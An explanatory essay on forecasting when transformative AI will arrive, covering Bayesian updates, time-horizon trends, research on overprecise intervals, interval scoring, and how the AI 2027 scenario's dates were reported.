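Benson-Tilsen also thinks most people have made only half of the necessary adjustment. When a program holds a fluent conversation, they conclude that it is surprisingly intelligent, but they should also conclude that fluent conversation takes less intelligence than they had assumed. He calls this second step the "missing update", and it can change a forecast a lot. Suppose a forecaster thinks fluent AI was 60% likely if AGI is near and 10% likely if it is far, which multiplies the odds that AGI is near by 6. The same AI then fails on unfamiliar problems, which the forecaster considers 30% likely if AGI is near and 90% likely if it is far. This failure divides the odds by 3, so the two observations together only double them. If the forecaster started with a 12% chance of AGI within ten years, fluency alone would raise it to 45%, but both observations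 together would raise it to 21%.

Demski had noticed such failures. Models explained category theory, a branch of mathematics, like a good textbook, then made basic mistakes when he asked about his own new ideas. But he thought these might be the ordinary faults of an early version, like those of the first aeroplanes. If so, the failures are about as likely whether AGI is near or far, so most of the factor of 6 remains. He also said he hadn't tried this with the reasoning models of the time. Forecasters who rely on such failures now have to look for them in much newer systems.

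Some evidence from 2026 is harder to fit into Benson-Tilsen's account. He had argued that language models do well on tasks that are short, easy to score and well covered in their training data. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes software engineering projects that would take people months or years, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. These projects are easy to check, as he would expect, but they aren't short, and some had no solution available on the internet. The post states its observations and limits its conclusion to one class of software task, which is much of what Benson-Tilsen asked for. It doesn't show how likely such projects would be if AGI were decades away.

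People who accept the same data can disagree about how much it should change a forecast. In a discussion at Transformer, a critic of METR's time-horizon graph insisted that the right update from it is zero, which means a Bayes factor of 1. *How to game the METR plot* complained that people in AI safety were making huge changes to their timelines because of the graph. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a forum post that criticized early forecasts based on the graph, listed what would change its author's mind, including original discoveries by language models and METR's results holding up. The post now carries a note from 2026 that says, "It looks like I was wrong!"

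### Automated research

Demski thought that AI could bring AGI closer by writing code well, even without being creative, because AI research has many more ideas than people to try them. A professor's plan might take several generations of graduate students 30 years to build. If AI cut that to a few weeks, researchers could test old ideas and learn from the results much faster.

Benson-Tilsen accepted that AI would speed up research, but thought it unlikely to make the research that matters more than about twice as fast. He thought the missing ideas were the kind most researchers never have, and that giving researchers more free time wouldn't produce proportionally more of them. He also doubted that the leading companies were looking for these ideas, and if they aren't, even tripling the speed of their work wouldn't help.

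Laplace's rule can show how much the chance of AGI depends on the size of the research speed-up. After n years of failure, the odds of success within the next m years are m to n + 1. If AI makes each of those m years worth s years of earlier research, the odds are multiplied by s, so the speed-up has the same effect as a Bayes factor of the same size. A twofold speed-up lasting ten years raises the chance of AGI in that period from 12% to 22%. METR's range for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times, would raise it to between 15% and 30% if the whole field sped up as much and all of the work led toward AGI. Reaching 50% would take about a sevenfold speed-up. Forecasters who expect AGI within ten years mainly because of automated research should therefore say how large a speed-up they expect, and when.

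By the end of the dialogue, Demski had tried to do something like this. Companies had made two major changes to how they train language models, in 2022 and 2024. At that rate, there would be only one or two more before AI became a big help to researchers. For his forecast to come true by 2030, those further changes had to be enough, or larger training runs alone had to be enough before the money ran out. He wasn't sure either was plausible, and lowered his probability to about 30%.

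### Expecting a trend to continue

Many people who expect transformative AI soon think they don't owe an explanation, because they are only expecting recent progress to continue. A commenter on *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* argued that about five years of AI research had turned machines that couldn't talk into machines that could talk, program and give advice, and that the burden of proof was on anyone who thought this would stop. In Benson-Tilsen's later exchange, the other person compared this to Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, and argued that in 1995 someone who expected the trend to break had more explaining to do than someone who expected it to last. Benson-Tilsen answered that transistors can't be smaller than atoms, so even then people could have estimated roughly when the doubling would have to end.

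The presumption held up well on the most widely used measure. A METR note (2026) by one of the main authors on its time-horizon work reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, whereas the paper's seven-month doubling time implied growth of about 2.4 times. It also warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

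But a forecast of AGI also needs a link between the measure and AGI, which the presumption doesn't provide. Demski pictured two people watching the water behind a dam. It has been rising exponentially for a long time and is now several feet deep. One of them is worried, and the other says the dam is very tall. In Benson-Tilsen's version, the water is rising fast because someone has just opened another dam upstream as far as it will go. He meant that AI had improved quickly by absorbing what humans have written, and that this source would run out. Demski thought the water from upstream was still arriving and might burst a second dam, by letting AI combine all the existing research.

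Benson-Tilsen also imagined someone who notices that carriages have gone from one horse to two, four and eight, and concludes that a team of horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become that powerful, but only after people invented engines. A long-run trend in what machines can do may continue because researchers keep finding new methods, in which case it is weak evidence of how far the present method will go. This weakens forecasts that rely on language models alone. It is less of a problem for forecasters who expect new methods to arrive at the same rate as before, though they then have to justify expecting that rate.

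If a forecaster already expects horizons to double every four months, another doubling on schedule gives them almost no new information about the date. It is informative only to people who expected something else. One of the forecasters behind AI 2027 said that METR's original graph moved his timeline slightly later because he had expected faster progress, while *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* listed the graph among the few things that had moved its author's timeline earlier.

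### When nothing happens

Time passing without AGI is evidence too. It rules out the dates that have gone by, and the forecaster has to spread their probability over the dates that remain. If s years have passed without arrival, the chance of arrival by year t is

P(T ≤ t | T > s) = [F(t) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)]

In the running example, the forecaster gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within two years. If it hasn't arrived by October 2028, the new median is the point where the original distribution reaches 55%, which is the first 10% plus half of the remaining 90%. The median therefore moves from year 8 (October 2034) to year 9.2 (about December 2035). The table shows how the forecast changes if the forecaster learns nothing else. The years in its second and fourth columns count from October 2026.

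| Years without arrival | Median | Wait still to come (median) | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | year 8 | 8 years | year 2 to 32 |
| 2 | year 9.2 | 7.2 years | year 3.1 to 34 |
| 5 | year 12.7 | 7.7 years | year 6.1 to 41 |
| 10 | year 19.2 | 9.2 years | year 11.3 to 52 |

This forecaster would say AGI is seven to nine years away for a whole decade without changing their mind, because their distribution is broad. Critics sometimes mock forecasters for this pattern. However, a forecaster whose median is still 2034 in October 2028 needs new evidence to justify it, although not very much. If AGI has not arrived by October 2028, the probability that it arrives by 2034 falls from 50% to 44%, and evidence with a Bayes factor of 1.25 raises it back to about 50%.

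For a forecaster who relies on a trend, uneventful years also count against the trend. Demski expected the yearly chance of superintelligence to fall sharply after 2030, partly because companies can't keep increasing their spending at the same rate. The computing power in the largest training systems had been growing about 3.5-fold a year, and he thought this growth might become difficult to sustain after 2028. His other reason was that if superintelligence hadn't arrived by 2030, he would doubt the whole approach. Benson-Tilsen found this suspicious. He could understand someone who put the chance of success at 10% every year, but not someone who thought AI was either a step or two away or decades away.

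A mixture of models can produce such a fall without a gap in the middle. The earlier forecast gave 80% of the weight to a trend model with an interval of 2 to 7 years and 20% to Laplace's rule. After five years without arrival, Laplace's rule has 46% of the weight, and after ten years, 91%. The chance of arrival in the next year is about 25% after three uneventful years, 22% after five and 5% after ten. The fall is steep because the trend model concentrated its probability in years that passed without arrival. Forecasters who expect such a fall should publish it in advance, so that readers can later tell whether they are following the original distribution or making excuses.

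### Revisions a forecaster can see coming

Yudkowsky argues that forecasters who can predict how they will change their minds should do so now. This follows from a rule called *conservation of expected evidence*. Under this rule, a forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is.

The running example follows this rule, even though the forecaster is 90% sure that the median will be later in two years' time. There is a 10% chance that AI will have arrived by then, which would raise the probability of arrival by 2034 to 100%. Otherwise, that probability would fall to 44.4%. The average is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 44.4%, or 50%, the same as today's probability, because the unlikely large rise balances the likely small fall. A forecaster can therefore know the likely direction of the next revision and still have no reason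 to make it early. They should revise now only if the expected changes don't balance.

The rule can constrain people who say what would convince them. One commenter under the dialogue doubted early dates because AI was so bad at running a small business or playing Pokémon, but promised to give early dates at least 75% if AI began to act competently on its own. When asked what that meant, the commenter accepted realistic software tasks that take people 8 to 16 hours as a test. Suppose the commenter thought AI had a 40% chance of passing this test by the end of 2026. Then their probability for early dates should already have been at least 0.4 × 75%, or 30%, in 2025. METR's horizons have since passed 16 hours, but its tasks are tidier than most real work, so the commenter and an opponent could still disagree about whether AI has met the condition. Such disputes are less likely when the promise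 names the test.

Demski had the opposite problem. His median was decades away after he talked with Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after he talked with Kokotajlo. If he can predict these shifts, and neither person is telling him anything new, he should keep his median somewhere in between. His fall from 50% to 30% during the dialogue, a Bayes factor of 2.3 against, is easier to defend because he reached it by working through steps he had not laid out before.

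### What the Metaculus medians show

Todd reported that the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was about 50 years away in 2020 and had moved up to 2031 by December 2024. Counting the medians from 2021, 2022 and 2023 given earlier, that is four moves in a row toward earlier dates. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all four being toward earlier dates would have been 1 in 16, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

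Whether the forecasters of 2020 were too confident depends on how wide their distribution was. If it had the shape of the running example, with a median of 50 years and an 80% interval of 12.5 to 200 years, it gave AGI about an 8% chance by 2031. Four uneventful years would have lowered this to about 7%, and raising it from there to 50% takes a Bayes factor of about 14. The actual years brought ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, so a factor of 14 is believable. But if forecasters follow the rule about expected evidence, a probability of 8% should reach 50% at most 16% of the time, because 16% of 50% is already 8%. Either something fairly surprising happened or the interval was too narrow, and we can't tell which from a single question. With an interval of 6 to 400 years, the forecasters would have started at 18%, and their probability could have reached 50% up to 35% of the time.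 The comparison is also rough because the people who answer on Metaculus change from year to year.

Since then the median has moved later, from 2031 to October 2032 as of July 2026. At least half of that move, and possibly all of it, is explained by time passing without AGI, so it doesn't necessarily show that forecasters have lost confidence in early dates. A forecast with the same shape and a median 6.5 years away would have moved about 11 months later over those 19 months for this reason alone. The actual move was between nine months and just under two years, depending on when in 2031 the earlier median fell.

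## Checking whether intervals are too narrow

A forecaster can narrow an interval because of good evidence or overconfidence, and the published dates look the same either way. Checking calibration normally takes many resolved forecasts, since about 80% of a calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals contain the answer. Transformative AI will arrive at most once and hasn't arrived yet, so forecasts of its arrival can't be checked this way.

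Even once the result is known, it will be only weak evidence about any one forecaster, because it is a single result. A calibrated forecaster misses with one 80% interval in five. Suppose an overprecise forecaster, whose intervals are too narrow, misses with half of them, and so is 2.5 times as likely to miss. A reader who thought the two types equally likely beforehand should put the probability of overprecision at 71% after a miss and 38% after a hit.

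Twenty independent questions would distinguish the two forecasters much better. The calibrated one would get 12 or fewer right only 3% of the time, compared with 87% for the overprecise one. But questions about AI are seldom independent, because unexpectedly fast progress would put many answers outside the forecaster's intervals at once. If hits on different questions have a correlation of 0.2, twenty questions provide only about as much information as four independent ones. So a forecaster also has to use evidence from other subjects, where researchers can look up the answers.

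### Experiments on overprecision

Alpert and Raiffa (2013), in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, a chapter first published in 1982, studied how well untrained people can assign probabilities to quantities they don't know. The participants named quantiles directly. As *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991) explains, someone might give one value that the truth has a 25% chance of falling below and another that it has a 75% chance of falling below. The two values form a 50% interval, which the researchers can compare with the true answer.

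McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90% intervals typically contain the truth only about half the time. To test whether expertise helps, they asked students at a Californian university and information technology professionals about both the university and the industry, so that each group was expert on one subject and novice on the other. Experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth but were also narrower. These effects cancelled out, so experts missed about as often as novices. An employee of an AI company may therefore give a more accurate central date than an outsider, but an interval that is just as likely to miss the true date.

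Overprecision means setting intervals that are too narrow, which is a different error from expecting AI too soon. In *Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy distinguish it from overestimation, such as when a student believes they got five quiz answers right but got only three. A forecaster's median could be much too late while their interval is also too narrow.

The way people are asked for an interval changes its width. In 2004 Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman asked some people for a single 80% interval. They asked others for two separate bounds, one with a 90% chance of being below the truth and one with a 90% chance of being above it. Both methods should give the same interval, but *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) reports that Soll and Klayman found more overconfidence with the single interval, and suggested that people consider more evidence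 when they have to think about each end. According to a forum post that Matthew Mandelkern co-wrote, the single intervals contained the truth 39% of the time, compared with 57% for the separate bounds.

If errors follow a bell curve, 80% intervals with a hit rate of 39% should have been about 2.5 times as wide, and those with a hit rate of 57% about 1.6 times as wide. Asking about each end separately therefore removed much, but not all, of the problem.

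Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, tested a more thorough method. They divided the whole range of possible answers into bins and asked participants to give each bin a probability, with the total adding up to 100%. They then calculated a 90% interval from those probabilities and compared it with the 90% intervals that people gave directly.

| What people estimated | Participants | Hit rate, direct 90% intervals | Hit rate, intervals from bins |
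|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature in Pittsburgh in a month | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| High temperature in Washington, DC, in a month | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which 20th-century US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The hit rate came close to 90% only in the first experiment. In that experiment, asking separately about the two ends of the interval did no better than asking for the interval directly, even though the resulting intervals were on average as wide as those from the bins. That weakens the case for using Soll and Klayman's method alone as a remedy.

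The bins may have helped partly by telling people which temperatures the researchers considered possible. To address this, Haran and colleagues limited everyone in the election experiment to the years from 1900 to 1999. Intervals from the bins still averaged 36 years, compared with 18 without them. People who had used the bins first also gave wider direct intervals afterwards, averaging 21 years compared with 16 for people who had not. The midpoints were no closer to the truth in any of the experiments, so the gain came from the spread of the estimates.

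In other methods, people judge an interval after someone has produced it. Haran and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which participants saw other people's 90% intervals and put less than 90% confidence in them. In another procedure, quoted in the blog post *How To Survey Confidence*, experts give a realistic lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, and only then say how confident they are that the limits contain the answer. The experts' 80% intervals contained the answer 68% of the time. A forecaster can combine these methods by showing a colleague the two dates without the percentage and asking how likely transformative AI is to arrive between them.

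### What carries over to dates decades away

These experiments give a forecaster reason to suspect that an interval set by intuition is too narrow. They don't show how much wider an AI timeline should be, because questions about next month's weather or the election of a past president are very different from questions about when a new technology will arrive. Lack of feedback could make AI forecasts worse, since weather forecasters see results within days but nobody has ever seen the result of a forecast of transformative AI. MIRI's 2013 essay gave this lack of feedback as a reason to expect experts to predict the date badly.

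Copying the laboratory correction gives implausible results for some forecasts, though it suits a range that someone has simply written down. Suppose a forecaster's 80% interval is 2 to 8 years, with a median of 4. Making it 1.6 times as wide on the logarithmic scale gives about 1.3 to 12 years, and making it 2.5 times as wide gives about 8 months to 23 years. But the larger correction would turn the running example, 2 to 32 years, into about three months to 260 years. That interval was already broad, and someone who had reached it by mixing several models would have allowed for much of the same error.

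Bins are easier to transfer to AI timelines, but the forecaster has to choose them. In the Washington experiment, people who used smaller bins spread their probability over more of them, but not enough to offset the smaller size, so their intervals were narrower. For arrival dates, equal ten-year bins draw attention to distant decades, while bins of 1–2, 2–4 and 4–8 years from now draw attention to the near future. A forecaster can fill in both sets, each with a bin for "never", and investigate any difference between the resulting intervals. Both sets elicit the same beliefs, so a large difference means those beliefs are not yet settled.

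It may also help to stop thinking of the arrival of transformative AI as unique. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, discusses research on seeing an uncertain event either as one case from a class with varying outcomes or as a single fact that someone could in principle know. Forecasters who think only about the path from today's AI to transformative AI are treating its arrival as a single fact. They can account for the variation between cases by asking how long other ambitious technologies took, as Davidson did.

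### A test that needs no answer

Sometimes a group's intervals can be shown to be too narrow before anyone knows the truth. In November 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini invited readers of *You should forecast the future of AI* to make predictions, partly because he kept meeting people with very confident opinions who would have been just as confident five years earlier. His 30 questions were about AI in 2027 and 2030, on subjects from laundry robots to the valuations of AI companies, and many asked for a 90% interval.

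In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) describes a question about what percentage of the other participants in a widely recognized programming contest the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat. An answer of "0% to 100%" was certain to be right, but people gave such narrow and scattered ranges that no single percentage fell inside more than half of them. The hit rate therefore could not exceed 50%, whatever happened in 2027. If all the forecasters had been calibrated, the expected rate would have been 90%.

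Carlini wrote that the overconfidence appeared on every question, both among people who expected AI to replace everyone's work and among people who thought it would never be useful. He published this analysis in February 2025, when it was too early to grade any answers. The exercise therefore shows that the group was overprecise, but not which members were, or whether they expected too much or too little of AI.

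The same test works for arrival dates. If half of a group gives 80% intervals of 2 to 8 years and the other half gives 10 to 40, at most half of the intervals can contain the actual wait. The forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ord and Erdil pass if we ignore differences in what they were forecasting, because their intervals of 1 to 25, 3 to 100 and about 4 to 109 years all contain any wait from about 4 to 25 years. However, passing is weak evidence of calibration, because a group that shares one narrow interval would also pass.

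### Which way past forecasts missed

To decide which end of an interval to move, a forecaster needs to know whether events usually came earlier or later than people predicted. In David Levy's 1989 survey about computer chess, about twice as many guesses were too late as too early. The early guesses ranged from 1992 to 1995, and the late ones from 1998 to 2056. The actual wait was eight years, so the earliest guess underestimated it by a factor of 2.7 and the latest overestimated it by a factor of 8.4.

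The participants guessed single years, but their guesses allow a rough test of interval width. Suppose each participant had given an interval from a quarter of the guessed wait to four times it, as in the running example. These intervals would have contained the right year for all 13 early guesses, the one correct guess and at least 17 of the 28 late ones. That is at least 31 of 43, or 72%, and more if any of the 11 people who said 2010 or later chose a year before 2022. A factor of four was therefore about right for an 80% interval on this question, in a field where progress was unusually steady.

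Forecasts of human-level AI erred in the opposite direction. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* collects 65 public predictions. All six made before 1980 predicted a shorter wait than the dataset's median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Among AI researchers who made predictions before 2000, the median predicted date was 1988, although there were only seven of them. Among everyone who made predictions before 2000, the median was 2024, so at least half of those predictions have now proved too early on the stricter definitions of human-level AI.

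Until transformative AI arrives, the record of past forecasts can show that some predicted it too early, but not that any predicted it too late. Lists of things AI has already achieved have a different bias, because they leave out predicted achievements that haven't happened yet. A fair count has to start with everything people predicted at a given time, whether or not it has happened.

A survey of 421 people about AI in 2025 comes closer to this standard, since every question had the same deadline. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

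| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
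| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Five of the seven results were above the median forecast. If each had been equally likely to fall on either side, five or more would have been above it 23% of the time, so the direction is weak evidence of a bias. The revenue figure was the most surprising because it was nearly twice the forecast, which was made only a year ahead by a group that mostly expected very rapid progress. Half of the group expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But comparing the results with the medians can't show how many people's intervals contained each result.

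Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 90% intervals that experts gave for AI milestones in the 2016 round of the survey by Grace and colleagues. The experts missed only once, when AI failed to beat people at the video game Angry Birds by the date they had been 90% sure it would. The article at first calls this result amazing, but after a comparison with the 2022 survey it doubts that the forecasters had really foreseen so much. Very wide intervals can also produce a good hit rate, so a good hit rate alone does not show skill.

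Other forecasts have clearly missed in both directions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which was far too low. Even if their probabilities were calibrated, about one in 43 of the events they gave 2.3% would happen, but people are much more likely to retell that one than the other 42. AI 2027 erred in the other direction on at least one prediction for 2025. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's grading of those predictions, the project acknowledged that it had initially overestimated how much AI would speed up programmers. The reader thought the true speed-up was hard to judge because most of the data were subjective reports, and users of one model had reported gains from 30% to 700%. Forecasters can't use a prediction to check their calibration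 if nobody can measure the result.

This history supports some width on both sides of the interval. The chess survey and the 2025 revenue forecast are reasons to move the lower end earlier, and the predictions from before 2000 are a reason to move the upper end later. But the evidence doesn't support equal width in years, because the chess guesses that were too early missed by at most five years, while one that was too late missed by 59.

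### The interval score

A forecaster can guarantee a hit by giving an interval of a thousand years, so the hit rate alone rewards vagueness. The *interval score* also charges for width. For an 80% interval from year l to year u, if AI arrives in year x, the score is

(u − l) + 10 × (number of years by which x falls outside the interval)

Lower scores are better. The multiplier is 2 divided by the probability left outside the interval, so it is 10 for an 80% interval and 20 for a 90% one.

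The penalty of 10 points for each year by which the interval misses gives forecasters a reason to report the interval they actually believe. Moving the upper end one year later always adds 1 point to the score, but it removes 10 if AI arrives after the new end. The move therefore lowers the expected score as long as the chance of such a late arrival is above 10%. The forecaster gets the best expected score by setting the upper end at the date with a 10% chance of a later arrival, which is the 90% quantile. By the same argument, the lower end belongs at the 10% quantile.

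The table applies this to four intervals. The last column is the average score a forecaster should expect if they believe the running example.

| Interval | Score if arrival is in 2033 | Score if arrival is in 2045 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 to 2034 | 6 | 116 | 90 |
| 2028 to 2058 | 30 | 30 | 59 |
| 2027 to 2090 | 63 | 63 | 74 |
| 2026 to 2126 | 100 | 100 | 105 |

For this forecaster, the century-long interval is worse than the six-year one, even though it is almost certain to contain the date. This makes the complaint that a range is "too wide to be useful" precise. An end is too far out if the forecaster gives less than a 10% chance to dates beyond it, and someone who does give 10% to arrival after 2126 has no reason to end the interval before then. Mandelkern argues in a co-written post that people's intervals are narrow partly because they trade accuracy for informativeness.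 The score specifies how to weigh the two, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess how narrow an interval the reader wants.

A worse forecast can still score better on a single outcome. The interval from 2028 to 2034 scores better than the one from 2028 to 2058 if transformative AI arrives before about the middle of 2036. Under the running example's probabilities, this has a 60% chance of happening, although the narrow interval scores much worse on average.

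The score also depends on the scale. If it is measured in years, very late arrivals dominate it, and it hardly matters whether the lower end is one year or two. A forecaster who cares about early dates can instead measure width and misses in doublings of the waiting time. The interval of 2 to 8 years is then 2 doublings wide, and the interval of 2 to 32 years is 4 doublings wide. If AI arrives in 2045, after 19 years, the first scores about 14.5 and the second scores 4. The best endpoints are still the forecaster's 10% and 90% quantiles, so the forecaster should give the same interval on either scale. But the choice of scale could change how two forecasters rank, so they should agree on it before they know the answer. Neither scale works for an interval with no finite upper end.

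### Scoring before the event

Until transformative AI arrives, we can calculate only a minimum score for each interval. Before 2034, the minimums for the intervals from 2028 to 2034 and from 2028 to 2058 are their widths, 6 and 30. The narrow forecast looks better during this period because it can't yet have been penalized for ending too early. If transformative AI still hasn't arrived in 2045, the narrow interval's minimum will be 116 and rising by 10 every year, while the wide interval's will still be 30. Ranking forecasters by these provisional scores would therefore be a mistake.

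Probabilities for fixed dates give a fairer comparison, since each date can be scored whether or not AI has arrived. One common measure, the *Brier score*, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster with a median of 4 years and an interval of 2 to 8 gives AI a 90% chance of arriving by October 2034, and the running example gives it 50%. If AI has not arrived by then, the forecaster scores 0.81 and the running example scores 0.25. If it has, the scores are 0.01 and 0.25.

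The same probabilities can be used to calculate how fast a reader's trust should shift as years pass without transformative AI. If it has not arrived by October 2030, the Bayes factor in favor of the broader forecast is 1.5, because that forecast gave a 74% chance of no arrival by then and the narrow one gave 50%. If it still has not arrived by October 2034, the factor is 5. Forecasters who differ only about the 2060s will have to wait much longer for this kind of evidence.

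Questions about the near future give faster feedback. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) lists two tasks in each of five areas, such as video games and mathematics. It gives AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one. A calibrated forecaster should expect AI to do about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. If the tasks were independent, AI would have only a 6% chance of doing two or fewer of the easier tasks, and the same chance of doing three or more of the harder ones. The first result would suggest that the forecaster had overestimated the speed of progress, and the second that they had underestimated it.

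Doing well on such questions doesn't show that someone's arrival date is right. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as people who expected them later. Epoch AI pointed out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean for the arrival of AI. To test that disagreement, they need questions they would answer differently. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose advice MIRI's essay quotes, recommends that rival camps choose such tests together and state in advance how much each side will change its mind after each possible result.

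## Reporting the interval and acting on it

Readers who are given an interval such as "2028 to 2058" also need to know the event, the median, the chance that the event never happens and the conditions the forecaster has assumed before they can score the forecast, compare it with another or plan around it. If the forecaster also gives the main reason for each end of the interval and the results that would change the dates, critics can dispute specific claims.

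### What to publish

Here is the running example written out in full, with a 5% chance of "never" and illustrative reasons:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date of forecast | October 2026 |
| Event | AI is able to do, unaided and at about human cost, the tasks that earned more than half of the world's wages in 2016. Actual use may come later. |
| Dates if the event ever happens | 10% by October 2028, 50% by October 2034, 90% by October 2058 |
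| Chance of never | 5% |
| Dates including "never" | 10% by November 2028, 50% by May 2035, 90% by late 2072 |
| Conditions | None. The dates allow for laws, wars and chip shortages that slow research. |
| Main reason for the early end | Time horizons on software tasks could reach a work-year in 2028, and companies' internal models may be ahead of public ones. |
| Main reason for the late end | Present methods may keep failing at messy work, and other ambitious technologies took many decades. |
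| What would make it earlier | AI completes month-long office projects without help by October 2028. This would double the odds of arrival by October 2034. |
| What would make it later | Time horizons double less than twice by October 2028. This would halve the same odds. |
| If nothing else changes | Without arrival by October 2028, the overall median moves to August 2036. |

Even a small chance that transformative AI never arrives moves the 90% date a lot, so a forecaster who publishes only one set of dates should say whether it includes that chance.

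Stating the size of each revision in advance makes it harder to explain a result away later. The current chance of arrival by October 2034 is 48%. Doubling the odds would raise it to 64%, and halving them would lower it to 31%. The forecaster should check that the possible revisions balance when weighted by their likelihood. If success at office projects seems much more likely than a stall in time horizons, 48% is probably already too low.

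The conditions matter more when people are trying to slow AI down. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. That year is a policy target, not a forecast. A forecaster who thinks governments might adopt such a plan should either account for that chance in the late end of the interval or state that the dates assume no such plan.

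For readers who won't study a table, the forecaster can say in one sentence that transformative AI might arrive by 2028, has about an even chance of arriving by 2035, and has a one in ten chance of not arriving by 2072.

### What a single year leaves out

In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord used Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts to show how much a forecaster leaves out by reporting only a single year. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI arrives by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050.

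Ord thinks almost everyone who hears "4 years" will understand something like "between 3 and 5 years". On a curve fitted to Kokotajlo's median and the ends of his interval, that window has only about a 17% probability. Ord imagines a smart policymaker who hears the whole distribution explained and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, since it could be next year or six presidential terms from now. Ord admits this undersells the forecast but considers it a much better summary than "4 years".

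The same distribution gives a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. Someone who plans only for the most likely term has a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

Ord also suspects that people who seem to disagree about timelines are often describing different parts of similar distributions. One person says AI could transform the world in a few years, and another replies that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Both are right in the running example, where arrival has an 18% chance of happening within three years and a 22% chance of happening in 10 to 20 years.

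### How AI 2027 became a prediction

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI that writes code speeds up AI research until AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Scott Alexander, a volunteer on the project, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other team members had later medians. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a 20% chance of events moving at least that fast.

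In August 2026, Lifland was still unsure how to describe the choice of timeline in AI 2027. He said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had tried to write what they thought was most likely on the main points, including the timeline, but that people could debate whether this meant the median or the mode. They knew that many of the details they had to fill in were unlikely.

The scenario reached a large audience, including, according to Axios, Vice President JD Vance. Many of the people who heard about it did not hear about the uncertainty. Inc.'s *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) opened by claiming that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. But by Alexander's summary, AI in the scenario could move against humans as early as 2030, and only if it turned out to be misaligned. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for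 its possible destruction of humanity* described Kokotajlo as having "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project responded with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It objected that some newspapers had implied the authors were confident about 2027, and that others had compared their old mode with a new median or model result. A reader of the Inc. article would see a move from 2027 to 2034, but by the project's own record, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, about two and a half years. The authors accepted part of the blame because they had not reported their old medians or new mode very prominently. In the comments on a forum copy of the paper, they said they had written to each publication. Only one answered, and it denied any error.

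Some of the newspapers had used another number that is easy to mistake for a median, the date a model gives when every input is set to its median. Suppose AI arrives as soon as either of two independent research routes succeeds, and each route has the waiting time of the running example. Setting both routes to their medians gives 8 years, but the true median is about 4.4 years because there is a good chance that at least one route will succeed before its median. The AI Futures Project now lists the mode, the median and this third date separately. Anyone who updates a forecast should do the same and compare only figures of the same kind for the same event.

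Ord expects critics to dismiss the authors, and perhaps the wider community, if 2027 passes without incident. How much trust the authors should lose depends on the probability they gave. If they gave a 20% chance to events moving as fast as in their scenario and a sceptic gave 1%, an uneventful 2027 favors the sceptic by a Bayes factor of only about 1.2. If they had been 95% sure, the factor would be about 20. Readers who mistook the scenario for a firm prediction will therefore greatly overestimate how strongly an uneventful year counts against the authors.

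### What "almost certainly" commits a forecaster to

Dario Amodei's public forecast was much narrower. Forethought quotes him as saying in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. It also quotes his statement a month later that the "country of geniuses" mentioned earlier would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030".

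"Almost certainly" could mean 90%, 95% or 99%, and these require very different amounts of evidence. In 2025 Laplace's rule gave AGI a 6.7% chance of arriving by 2030. Raising that to 90% takes a Bayes factor of 126, to 95% takes 266, and to 99% takes almost 1,400. A reader of the AI Futures Project's clarification recommended that forecasters agree on what such words mean, but writing the percentage next to the word is simpler.

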